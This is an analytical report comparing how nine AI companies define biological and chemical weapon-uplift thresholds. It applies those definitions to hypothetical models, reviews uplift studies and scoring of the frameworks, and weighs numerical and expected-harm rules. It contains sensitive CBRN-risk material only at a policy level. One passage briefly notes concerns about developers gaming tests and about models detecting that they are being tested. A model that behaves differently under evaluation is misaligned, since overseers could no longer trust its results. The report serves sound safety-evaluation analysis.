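Model B gives a well-funded team of experienced biologists meaningful help towards a novel agent more dangerous than the known ones, but it is useless to a novice. It speeds up the team's work, though they would still need leading specialists and their success would remain uncertain.

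Model C gives a science graduate enough help to reliably make and use a known chemical weapon. It is the only model that does, and it gives no help with biology.

For now, we assume the harm in each case is large enough to meet every company's definition and that there are no safeguards. "Crossed" means the model reaches at least one of the company's thresholds. For Microsoft, only High and Critical count. "Cannot tell" means the words that decide the case are undefined or support both answers.

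| Company | Model A: known agent, rival equally helpful | Model B: experts, novel agent | Model C: chemical only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crossed: "significantly help" | Not crossed: "functionally substitute" | Crossed: "chemical and/or biological" |
| OpenAI | Crossed: "tools available in 2021" | Cannot tell: "enable an expert" | Crossed: "biological or chemical threats" |
| Google DeepMind | Crossed: "baseline without generative AI" | Cannot tell: "low to medium resourced" | Crossed: "chemical" |
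| Meta | Crossed: "substantially contribute" | Crossed: "meaningfully accelerate" | Crossed: "biological or chemical weapons" |
| Microsoft | Cannot tell: "meaningful uplift" | Crossed: "meaningful uplift to an expert's" ability | Crossed: "known CBRN threat" |
| Amazon | Not crossed: "beyond other publicly available research or tools" | Not crossed: "non-subject matter expert" | Crossed: "CBRN weapon" |
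| G42 | Crossed: "enabling an individual" | Crossed: "facilitating the design" | Not crossed: "biological weapon" |
| Magic | Cannot tell: "increases the accessibility" | Cannot tell: "can synthesize" | Not crossed: "bioweapon" |
| xAI | Cannot tell: depends on refusals | Cannot tell: depends on refusals | Cannot tell: depends on refusals |

Of the 27 verdicts, 14 are "crossed", five are "not crossed" and eight are "cannot tell". Meta's thresholds are the only ones that all three models cross. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same verdicts, for different reasons, and no other two companies have matching verdicts.

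Some of these verdicts are arguable, and a company's staff might know how it interprets a word that outsiders find vague. But the Seoul Commitments call for thresholds that somebody can assess, and a government or customer can't use an interpretation the company hasn't published.

### Model A and the choice of baseline

The verdict on Model A depends on whether the company counts its rivals' models.

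OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so it does not count newer AI models that offer the same help. A graduate with the 2021 tools could not have made the agent, so Model A crosses the threshold. It also crosses Google DeepMind's, because a footnote defines the additional harm relative to a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons has no stated baseline, but its wording concerns whether the model helps, so Model A's help counts even if another model would have given the same help. The same reasoning applies to G42's word "enabling".

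Amazon's threshold gives the opposite result. It covers only uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", and a rival's free model is a publicly available tool. An executive who wanted to release Model A could rely on this wording. Amazon could reply that it had search engines in mind, since internet search is the only example in its framework, but the wording isn't limited to them.

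The result under Microsoft's threshold is uncertain because "uplift" is a comparison, and the quoted levels do not specify a baseline. The Low level comes closest, since it includes models that respond with information already available to the public, but it is unclear whether a rival chatbot's answers count as public. Magic's threshold contains two tests that give conflicting results for Model A. A non-expert can make the agent with the model's help, which suggests that Model A crosses the threshold. But Magic also refers to guidance that "increases the accessibility" of such weapons, and Model A does not make them more accessible than they already were.

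The choice of baseline matters more over time. Suppose 5 in 100 graduates could complete a demanding exercise with 2021 tools, and each new model raises the number by two. After ten models, 25 in 100 succeed. A company that compares each model with the best one already available never measures more than two points of uplift, while a company with a fixed 2021 baseline measures 20 by the tenth model. If every company uses a moving baseline, models can go from harmless to dangerous without any company crossing its own threshold.

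A fixed baseline becomes less useful as models improve, because more of them will beat the tools of 2021, until the threshold no longer separates one new model from another. A realistic comparison group also becomes harder to find, because people no longer work with those tools. These problems are a reason to add higher thresholds, as OpenAI has done, rather than let the baseline change over time.

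The argument for counting rivals is that withholding Model A would protect nobody if an attacker could download the other model instead. Google DeepMind accepts a version of this argument, but applies it after a model has crossed the threshold. When the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If similar models have few safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons, the marginal risk of its own release is probably low. OpenAI also discusses "marginal risk" in its chapter on safeguards rather than in its definition of thresholds.

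Google's order of steps is better than Amazon's, even if both companies end up releasing Model A, because Google first has to recognise that the model is dangerous and then justify the release. Under Amazon's framework, the model never crosses the threshold, so there is nothing to justify. But Google's approach still allows a circular excuse, because two companies with equally capable models could each point to the other's release as the reason its own adds little risk. The excuse is strongest when the rival has released its model's weights, because nobody can recall them, and much weaker when the rival could still add safeguards or withdraw the model.

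Meta used to have the most permissive test. In the framework that METR quoted in December 2025, a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Model A could not have met that test, because a second model gives the same help. OpenAI's 2021 baseline was close to the opposite, since it excluded every later rival from the comparison.

The gap is now much smaller. Model A reaches Meta's high level because it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, and Meta chose its outcomes by considering what people could do without general-purpose AI. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains in only half of the definition of the critical level. It can still affect a model's level, because a Meta model could stay at high if a rival's model were equally helpful. Meta requires safeguards before deployment at the high level and also restricts further development at the critical level.

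### Model B and help for experts

Amazon's only CBRN threshold concerns help to a "non-subject matter expert". Model B does not help such a person, so it does not cross the threshold, however much it helps a professional.

One reason to concentrate on non-experts is that a model that helps them adds more people to the pool of possible attackers. There are far more non-experts than experts, and experts can already do some of the work unaided. But a few experts with a novel agent could do more damage than many beginners with a known one. OpenAI gives this as the reason for its Critical threshold, saying that a novel agent of the most dangerous class could kill millions of people and that society would have few defences ready. Six of the nine companies have wording for experts or novel agents. Amazon, Google DeepMind and xAI do not, although Google's threshold is broad enough to include some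 experts.

Tiered schemes can cover both groups, but Microsoft and OpenAI arrange the tiers differently. Microsoft rates meaningful uplift to an expert working on a novel threat as High, the same level as uplift to a science graduate working on a known one. OpenAI puts the graduate under High and the expert under Critical, and says that at Critical it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If Model B does "enable" an expert in OpenAI's sense, it would be at Microsoft's second-highest level, while OpenAI would halt its development.

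Microsoft draws only a fine distinction between its High and Critical levels. It rates an expert's "novel" threat as High and a "highly dangerous novel threat" as Critical, but the quoted levels do not define how dangerous a new weapon of mass destruction must be to count as highly dangerous.

The verb in a threshold often determines whether a model crosses it. G42's threshold covers "facilitating" the design of a much more damaging weapon, and one of Meta's scenarios is a group that can "meaningfully accelerate" its work on a novel agent. Model B does both. OpenAI's and Magic's wording seems to require that the expert can complete the work with the model's help, and nobody knows whether Model B's users could. A company that wanted early warning would choose a verb like "accelerate", because a model will probably speed up a weapons project before it can make an otherwise impossible one succeed.

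Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the hardest to reach. The model must "functionally substitute" for experts who number in the hundreds worldwide, from the design of the agent to its use. Model B leaves the team dependent on those specialists, so it does not cross the threshold. It would have come closer to meeting Anthropic's previous wording, quoted by METR, which included "substantially accelerating existing processes" in state weapons programmes. The current version is unusually precise. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

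Google DeepMind classifies attackers by their resources rather than their skill, which makes some sense because laboratories and materials cost money. Under this classification, a brilliant scientist with a small budget is a low-resourced actor, unlike a mediocre team with a generous sponsor. The threshold contains no figure for where "medium" ends, so it is unclear whether Model B's well-funded team falls inside it.

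Amazon's single threshold also has no intermediate level below it to show how close a model is to reaching it, which Commitment II obliges companies to monitor. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to flag when a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. In April 2026 it added the lower "tracked" level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of that update, considers the new level an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

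A tier makes a scheme stricter only if it changes what the company has to do, so a scheme with more tiers is not always stricter. The lowest tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes models that give experts a minor uplift, and it serves to describe ordinary models.

### Model C and chemical weapons

Six of the nine thresholds clearly cover Model C. G42's and Magic's do not, because they apply only to biological weapons. G42's threshold is otherwise one of the broader ones. It covers both Model A and Model B, and METR quotes a passage in which the company also promises to work on the risks of biological design tools, which are specialised models for designing biological molecules and systems. But a G42 model could teach a beginner to make a chemical weapon and remain below every threshold in the company's framework.

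The ministers in Seoul named both biological and chemical weapons. Biological weapons may be worse, because an infectious agent, unlike a chemical one, can spread far beyond the place of an attack. OpenAI gives the same reason for testing biological capabilities first. This is a reason to prioritise biological weapons, but it does not justify leaving out chemical weapons altogether.

OpenAI's High threshold covers "known biological or chemical threats", so Model C crosses it. However, OpenAI says in a footnote that it will prioritise biological evaluations and use them as indicators for the whole category. Model C would do badly on those evaluations, so unless OpenAI also ran chemical ones, it could conclude in good faith that the model was below High.

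OpenAI's summary of the threshold also emphasizes biological harm. *ChatGPT agent*, the company's safety report for a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, described the defined threshold as meaningfully helping a novice "to create severe biological harm". This description omitted chemical harm, although the category was still formally named "Biological and Chemical". The omission may be shorthand, but it is consistent with the choice of tests.

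The upper levels also cover chemical weapons less. Meta's outcome for novel weapons covers only biological ones, as does the second half of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns models that work without human help. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons explicitly includes chemical ones but requires harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and a weapon that does not spread from person to person seems unlikely to cause that much harm.

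The assessment of Model C changes again without the assumption about harm. An attack that killed two hundred people would fall short of severe harm as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines it. OpenAI's newer framework uses the same wording as the *Preparedness Framework* for its threshold for helping novices, but its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The casualty figure in the earlier document is at least twenty times as high.

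Google DeepMind's tracked level would probably cover the smaller attack. Meta's term "medium-impact" might include it, although Meta also requires the outcome to be large in scale and devastating. Anthropic's threshold probably would not cover it, because the company uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic addresses legal definitions in a separate compliance framework for California's AI safety law. An assessor who reads only each company's better-known document could therefore miss a lower limit in the other.

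### xAI's answer rate

An assessor cannot apply xAI's August 2025 threshold to any of the three models as described, because the threshold depends on how often a model refuses, and the descriptions cover only what the models can do.

A model can stay below an overall limit and still be dangerous in one area. Suppose half the test questions concern chemistry, and Model C refuses every biological question but answers 8 in 100 of the chemical ones. Its overall rate is 4 in 100, below the limit, but an attacker interested in chemical weapons would still get some answers and could keep asking. Conversely, if any attempt counts as an answer, a weak model that replies to everything with useless information would fail.

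xAI's method does have a real advantage. A limit on answers applies to the model that people will actually use, with its safeguards in place, and gives a result that two testers with the same questions could compare. The company was still reporting this kind of measure in the spring of 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives the model's response rate to harmful queries and finds that it refused almost all of them in chat, even under adversarial attack. Such a result is good evidence about refusals. It does not reveal how dangerous the model would be if someone got round them, or stole it. The other eight companies start with that question, at least on paper, so an answer rate would work better as a test of safeguards alongside a capability threshold than as a replacement for one.

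### What nearly all the thresholds share

Eight of the nine companies describe the danger as a model helping someone who wants to cause harm. Seven of those eight refer explicitly to people without expert training, and Google DeepMind comes close with its "low to medium resourced actors". The case they share is therefore a model that enables people to make a known biological weapon they could not otherwise make. An assessor comparing companies should start with that case and state the baseline.

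The same eight companies also share a weakness, because none of them gives a number for how much help is too much. Instead, they use words like "significantly", "meaningful", "substantially" and "material". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found such subjective language throughout the field, often without any measurable condition behind it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that the fuller frameworks from the leading companies sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

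A threshold's meaning can vary by several orders of magnitude if it doesn't state what share of novices a model must enable. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold doesn't specify whether that share is 0.01% or 100%. Among a million people with the relevant training, 0.01% is a hundred people. That many new potential weapon-makers would alarm governments, but a trial with a few dozen volunteers would almost certainly include none of them.

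The frameworks also rarely require a company to stop immediately when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI may deploy a High model with sufficient safeguards, Meta may do the same once it has reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and Amazon withholds a model only until its safeguards are adequate. The Seoul text permits this. Crossing a threshold therefore does not necessarily mean that a model is too dangerous to release, and a company with a low threshold and strong safeguards may be more cautious than one with a threshold so high that its models never reach it.

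### Does the variety matter?

Some variety is reasonable because the companies make different products. Magic was developing coding models when it wrote its policy. Meta has released model weights for others to modify, so it tests what a skilled user could do by retraining a model. Such retraining matters less for a company that keeps its models on its own servers. These differences should affect how companies test their models and which safeguards they choose.

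The science is also young. METR quotes Microsoft's explanation that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while the understanding of these risks is still "nascent and evolving". If every company had adopted the same threshold in 2024, they might all have made the same mistake. Companies have also learned from one another. In a footnote to its framework, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and the two companies now use nearly the same test for whether a danger is "net new". Meta's retreat from "uniquely enable" also suggests that companies can correct poorly worded thresholds.

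Each company's threshold applies only to its own models. This weakens the argument that nine different thresholds offer better protection than one because each of the three imagined models crosses at least three of them. G42's threshold considers help given to experts, for example, but it doesn't apply to an Amazon model that gives such help. Nor does Amazon's attention to chemical weapons reduce the chemical risk from a G42 model.

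Product differences also do not explain the threshold differences that decided most of the test cases. Amazon and OpenAI both offer general-purpose models to a wide range of customers. A science graduate with a known agent is equally dangerous whichever company's model helped, so there is no obvious reason for only one of the two companies to count a rival's free model in the baseline. The early state of the science does not explain this difference either, because choosing a baseline requires only a decision about what to measure, not a new experiment.

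Companies' public statements about their thresholds are hard to use because the thresholds have no common meaning. If Amazon and OpenAI each announced that a new model had not crossed its threshold, the announcements would sound the same. OpenAI's would mean that the model gave novices little more help than the tools available in 2021, while Amazon's could mean only that the model was no riskier than what was already on the market. A government that wanted to know which model posed the greater risk would have to ask for the test results instead.

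The companies' own plans also depend on comparison. Google DeepMind says that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole field applies them. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, and it concedes that one company's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Companies need an agreed way to establish whether such conditions have been met. If Anthropic thinks a rival's model has crossed a threshold and the rival does not, the two may never agree on whether the rival is doing the same as Anthropic.

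Companies could fix this without full uniformity. Each could keep its own tests and safeguards, state all six parts of its threshold, and report how its models perform against both a shared baseline and its own. Several researchers have proposed going further and setting a common numerical limit, but even the more modest step would have resolved three of the "cannot tell" verdicts above. Microsoft's and Magic's verdicts on Model A depend on the baseline, and Google DeepMind's on Model B depends on who counts as medium-resourced.

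## Testing whether a threshold can be measured

The Seoul commitments require that a breach of a threshold be assessable, but words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" make that hard. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that a threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict.

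To meet that standard, a company needs a test, a score that counts as crossing the threshold, a safety margin and a stated risk tolerance. Suppose a company gives 200 science students a planning exercise and lets half of them use its model. It announces beforehand that the model crosses the threshold if it raises the average mark by 20 points out of 100. Because the exercise may miss some of what the model can do, the company adds safeguards once the rise reaches 15. It chose 20 because it estimates that a larger rise would push the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack above one in 100,000, the most it will accept. An outsider with the marks could check whether the model had crossed the threshold, and could also dispute the company's estimate or the level of risk it accepts.

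### Question sets and expert red-teaming

The easiest test to run is a set of questions with known answers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model scored about 52% in spring 2026 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which draws on hands-on laboratory knowledge, compared with about 22% for human experts. Such a score is good evidence that a model knows things an attacker might need, but much weaker evidence that a novice could get the knowledge out of the model, notice a wrong answer and do the laboratory work.

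Question sets also become less useful once models score near the maximum, because the scores can no longer separate a new model from the last one. OpenAI has acknowledged that this happened to its long-form questions on biological threats. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also worried about developers gaming the tests and about models detecting that they are being tested.

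A low score is more useful than a high one if it reflects the model's full ability, because a model that fails basic questions is unlikely to help anyone learn the subject. The Berkeley researchers recommend screening models with question sets first, then using expert red-teaming if the score suggests a danger.

In red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and try to get dangerous help from it. They can cover sensitive details that a public question set has to leave out. The Berkeley researchers want specialists to test a version of the model without safeguards and to try training it further, since an attacker who obtained the model could do the same. But specialists know what to ask and which answers to ignore, so a successful session shows what an expert can extract, which may be far more than a novice could.

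### Controlled uplift studies

An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't, which is close to what most published thresholds describe. Two studies from 2026 show that the results depend heavily on the study design.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, turned "material uplift" into criteria that a tester can apply. For biology, a "non-expert" had to have passed at least one relevant university-level course but not completed a degree in the field. The scenarios involved at least 100 casualties. The baseline was public tools, and the comparison group used a traditional search engine, not a rival's model.

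Participants in three groups wrote attack plans. One group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise the plans on the second. Another group never had the model, and the third had it from the start. Experts rated each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which group it came from. Plans written with the model sometimes received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

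The comparison between people who started with the model and people who started without it is stronger than the revision test. No group spent a second day revising its plans without the model, so some of any improvement in the revision test could come from the extra day. Also, experts marking a plan can only estimate whether it would work.

The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a laboratory without guidance on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The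 other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, with the largest difference in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

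This result does not prove that the models were safe. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and the researchers warned against treating the result as a worst case. The participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. The models are more than a year old and well behind today's. But the trial is good evidence of a gap between test scores and practical help. The researchers chose models that did well on biology question sets, yet the novices got little out of them, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

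Other uplift studies use only computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a science background answered written questions, and 47 with science and programming experience did longer computing tasks. The tasks included the Virology Capabilities Test. Such a study can show whether novices with a model can find and use information, but not whether they could keep cells alive. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer exercises and laboratories. It recommends measuring finding information, planning, solving problems, physical work and recovering from failure separately.

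Small studies can also produce false reassurance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning exercise in which ten people used the new Beam model and ten used a rival, Kimi K3. The developer acknowledges that the study is not statistically significant and treats it as one input among several. With ten people in each group, an increase from one success to five would not be significant by the usual test. Because the exercise only compared the two models with each other, it could not show whether either was more dangerous than a search engine.

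The opposite error can occur in a very large study, where a tiny effect can be statistically significant. A usable threshold therefore needs a minimum effect size as well as a significance test, and a study large enough to detect an effect of that size.

### What SaferAI found in the frameworks

Few of these details appear in the companies' frameworks. The most thorough check is SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each criterion gets a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores.

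| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| **Median** | **18%** | **17%** |

The second column is the most relevant here because it covers thresholds and risk tolerance. SaferAI looked for a tolerance that combines severity with probability, such as at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a thousand deaths. No company states one. OpenAI and xAI describe how severe a harm would have to be (in xAI's case, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage), but not what probability of such a harm they would accept. No company documents how it arrived at its tolerance.

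SaferAI gives eight of the twelve companies 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and its standard example of the problem is the undefined phrase "meaningful uplift". No company scores above 10% for measurable limits on its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. That seems harsh on xAI, whose limit on answers to restricted questions looks like such a limit. SaferAI also found no company that had shown in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.

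The scores rate companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a company that tests carefully but has a thin framework scores badly, and one that breaks its written promises can still score well. SaferAI points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing results. A company also gets credit for having a threshold, even if it has set that threshold far too high. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which it has since replaced.

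Small differences between companies' scores mean little, because SaferAI chose the weights and its staff had to judge whether a passage "partially" or "moderately" addressed a criterion. SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while another assessor, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it counted evidence from outside the frameworks. Interpreting the overall level of the scores also needs care, because SaferAI deliberately chose a benchmark from industries with decades of practice. A fairer comparison is with a framework that combined the companies' best existing practice on every criterion, which would score 54%, three times the median.

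The finding about risk tolerance is more reliable than the scores because it doesn't depend on SaferAI's weights. Any reader can check whether a framework contains a probability.

### The Berkeley proposal: a rise of 25 points

The Berkeley researchers had proposed numerical thresholds in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline. Under their proposal, a model presents an intolerable risk if it adds at least 25 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success at any stage of an attack, or to the marks experts give an attack plan for accuracy or completeness. Anthropic had earlier set a "Yellow Line" at a 25-point rise in accuracy and a higher "Red Line" at the point where a non-expert reached the level of an expert. The Berkeley researchers chose the lower line to leave a margin of safety.

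Suppose 30 in 100 novices can complete a stage with a search engine. The model has crossed the threshold if 55 can complete the stage with its help, but not if only 50 can. Two assessors with the same results would agree on whether the model had crossed this threshold, but they might disagree on whether it provided "meaningful uplift".

The rule works badly when the chance of success without the model is very low, as it normally is for weapons that almost nobody can make. If 1 in 1,000 novices could complete a stage unaided and 50 in 1,000 could with the model, the number of capable people would rise fifty-fold, but the success rate would rise by only 4.9 percentage points, about a fifth of what the rule requires.

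Applying the rule to each stage separately solves only part of this problem. A single stage is easier than a whole attack, so the starting chance of success is higher and a 25-point rise is more likely. But smaller gains across several stages can add up. If a model raised the chance of completing each stage of a five-stage attack from 50% to 70%, no stage would cross the threshold, but the chance of completing all five would rise from about 3% to 17%.

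A 25-point increase can be demanding, as the laboratory trial illustrates. If an assessor treated the trial's three core tasks as one stage, models would have had to raise completion from 6.6% to almost 32%, nearly a fivefold increase. Even the large effect that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial, a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, would have been less than 25 points.

The cell-growing task shows why the margin of safety matters. Success was 13.5 points higher with models, well below the 25-point threshold, but a rough calculation from the number of people who succeeded gives a 95% range from about 2 points worse to 29 points better. The Berkeley researchers say a company can compare the threshold with either the average result or the upper end of the range. The models pass under the first rule but not the second, and the researchers would then want a larger study to narrow the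 range. A company that hasn't chosen a rule before seeing the results can choose whichever one suits it.

The proposal has a separate rule for tests that compare novices with experts. A model crosses the threshold if it raises novices' scores at least halfway to the experts' level and by at least 10 points. If novices score 10 and experts 40, the model has to bring novices to 25, a rise of only 15 points. This rule suits hard tasks better, but the 10-point minimum brings back some of the original problem. If novices score 0 and experts only 15, a model would have to close two-thirds of the gap.

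The researchers called their figures illustrative and argued for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. A 25-point rise is a sensible trigger for closer study, but as the definition of intolerable risk it leaves out how many people might try an attack and how many would die if one succeeded.

### Expected harm

Anterola and colleagues include both. For each way of attacking, they calculate:

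expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The risk from a model is the difference between the results with and without it, added up over all methods of attack.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 |
| Deaths per success | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| **Expected deaths per year** | **20** | **150** |

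The model adds 130 expected deaths per year. This is an average, so most years would have no successful attack and a rare year would have thousands of deaths. The chance of a successful attack rises by only 0.4 percentage points, which would be too small to count under the Berkeley rule.

The method also accounts for how a company releases its model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the company's servers. The factor is lower if only vetted customers have access, and it can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. If vetting cut the exposure to a tenth, the added harm in the example would fall to 13 expected deaths per year. A company with a stated tolerance of 20 could then release the model to vetted customers but not to the public. That would give the Seoul text's phrase "unless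 adequately mitigated" a numerical meaning.

But the answer is only as good as the estimates behind it. If the chance of success with the model were 2 in 1,000 instead of 5 in 1,000, the added harm would be 40 expected deaths per year, and at 20 in 1,000 it would be 580. An assessor would need good evidence to choose between those figures, and no such evidence exists for biological weapons.

Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum threshold for hacking, where they could draw on crime surveys, reported losses and tests in simulated computer networks. They did not assign numbers to any of the three terms for biology. They describe the modern success rate of sophisticated biological attacks as effectively zero because such attacks are so rare. Nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can offer estimates, but they have no record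 of past attacks to correct them against.

Anterola and colleagues found no test that covered an attack from planning to delivery, had been independently validated, and still left room for models to score higher. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. Where a stage has several routes, they use the chance that at least one works. If a model doubles an attacker's chance of getting through the planning stage, it doubles the chance of overall success. But the overall chance remains tiny if a later stage that depends on physical skill has a success rate of one in a thousand. Most tests measure the early stages, which depend on information, and models already score at or near the maximum on some of these tests. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to meeting all three criteria, but no other company runs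 them and outsiders cannot repeat them.

The physical barriers may not last, either. Anterola and colleagues point to specialised design tools and laboratory automation, which could turn some practical problems into problems that information can solve. If that happens, an estimate that was right in 2025 could be badly wrong two years later.

That leaves expert judgement as the main source of numbers, and the laboratory trial is a reason to treat it with caution. In a related survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. They overestimated both the novices and the models, even though the exercise was supervised and success was clearly defined. Estimates for a real attack would be harder to make, and nobody could check them in the same way.

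Anterola and colleagues therefore specified a rule for future use instead of a number for today. Experts would estimate a model's effect on each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulated scenarios. A model would cross the threshold if, at the 90th percentile of those scenarios, it increased the chance of success by more than a ratio set in advance, such as a doubling. With that ratio, a doubling in one scenario out of ten would be enough. The gains would have to come mainly at the hardest stages, so a model could not cross the threshold just by being good at planning.

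This rule would catch the fifty-fold increase that the Berkeley rule misses. But a ratio alone treats a rise from one in a billion to two in a billion the same as a rise from 10% to 20%. An assessor also needs the number of attempts and the harm per success to know which rise matters.

### Is the science too young for numbers?

Microsoft has defended qualitative thresholds by arguing that the understanding of these risks is still developing. In its first framework, Meta said it hoped that publishing its approach would encourage research on "the quantification of risks and benefits", which implies that the research was not yet good enough.

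The companies have a strong case against a single number for biological risk. Researchers who tried to find one concluded that they could not defend it. The trial's organisers had expert advice and a pilot study but still overestimated the internet group's success rate almost threefold, so a company that had based a threshold on their assumption would have had to revise it. SaferAI's results also offer the companies some support. Even a framework with the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas, and SaferAI takes this as a sign that the industry lacks robust methods.

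Vague thresholds can also lead to cautious decisions. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models could help with biological weapons. None of them needed a precise estimate of the risk to do this, but the precaution depended on each company's own judgment of how much doubt was acceptable.

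The immaturity of the science is a much weaker defence of thresholds with no test attached. Gupta and colleagues used the science of 2026 to define the participants, the baseline and the scope of the attack before they measured anything. Some of their criteria may be wrong, but a critic can identify which. Anthropic had a 25-point line years earlier and has since used a doubling as a signal in its expert trials. OpenAI's framework sets a numerical threshold for AI that improves itself, although the science of self-improving AI is hardly more mature than the science of biological risk. That threshold is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

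Companies themselves have also had trouble applying vague thresholds. Anterola and colleagues quote what Anthropic wrote about its threshold for known weapons in its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7: "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". Anthropic added that many existing models had already crossed its threshold for novel weapons, if taken literally. It has since rewritten that threshold. If Anthropic's own staff could not be confident with all the test results available to them, outsiders have little chance of judging whether a model has crossed a threshold.

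The eight companies that rely on descriptions of help should therefore get a "no" for borderline models on question 5 of the checklist, which is whether a competent outsider with the evidence could tell if a model has crossed the threshold. An outsider could still recognise an extreme case, such as a model that knows no biology. xAI's limit of August 2025 gets a "yes" if the outsider has the test questions, but only as a test of refusals.

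The Seoul text contains no exemption for immature science, and it allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. A company could therefore adopt a provisional rule now. For example, it could set a maximum rise of 15 points over a search engine baseline on a named laboratory task, and apply that limit to the upper end of the 95% range. If the task turned out to be a poor guide to real attacks, the company could replace it and publish its reasons.

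The missing risk tolerance is the hardest gap to excuse, because choosing one requires no experiment. A company can decide to accept at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of contributing to a thousand deaths, even if it doesn't yet know whether its models meet that limit. Better biological research will not settle the choice, because it is about how much danger the company may impose on other people.

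## Judging whether the Paris deadline made a difference

There is fairly good evidence that the Paris deadline led a few companies to publish thresholds, but much weaker evidence that it improved any threshold. Eight signatories had a threshold for biological weapons by the time of the Paris summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, and Magic published its threshold in July 2024, months before it signed the commitments. The deadline could therefore have produced at most four of the thresholds, those from Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft.

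### From the first framework to the Paris summit

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, make safety pledges to the White House |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework |
| Before the Bletchley summit, November 2023 | The UK government asks companies to publish their safety policies |
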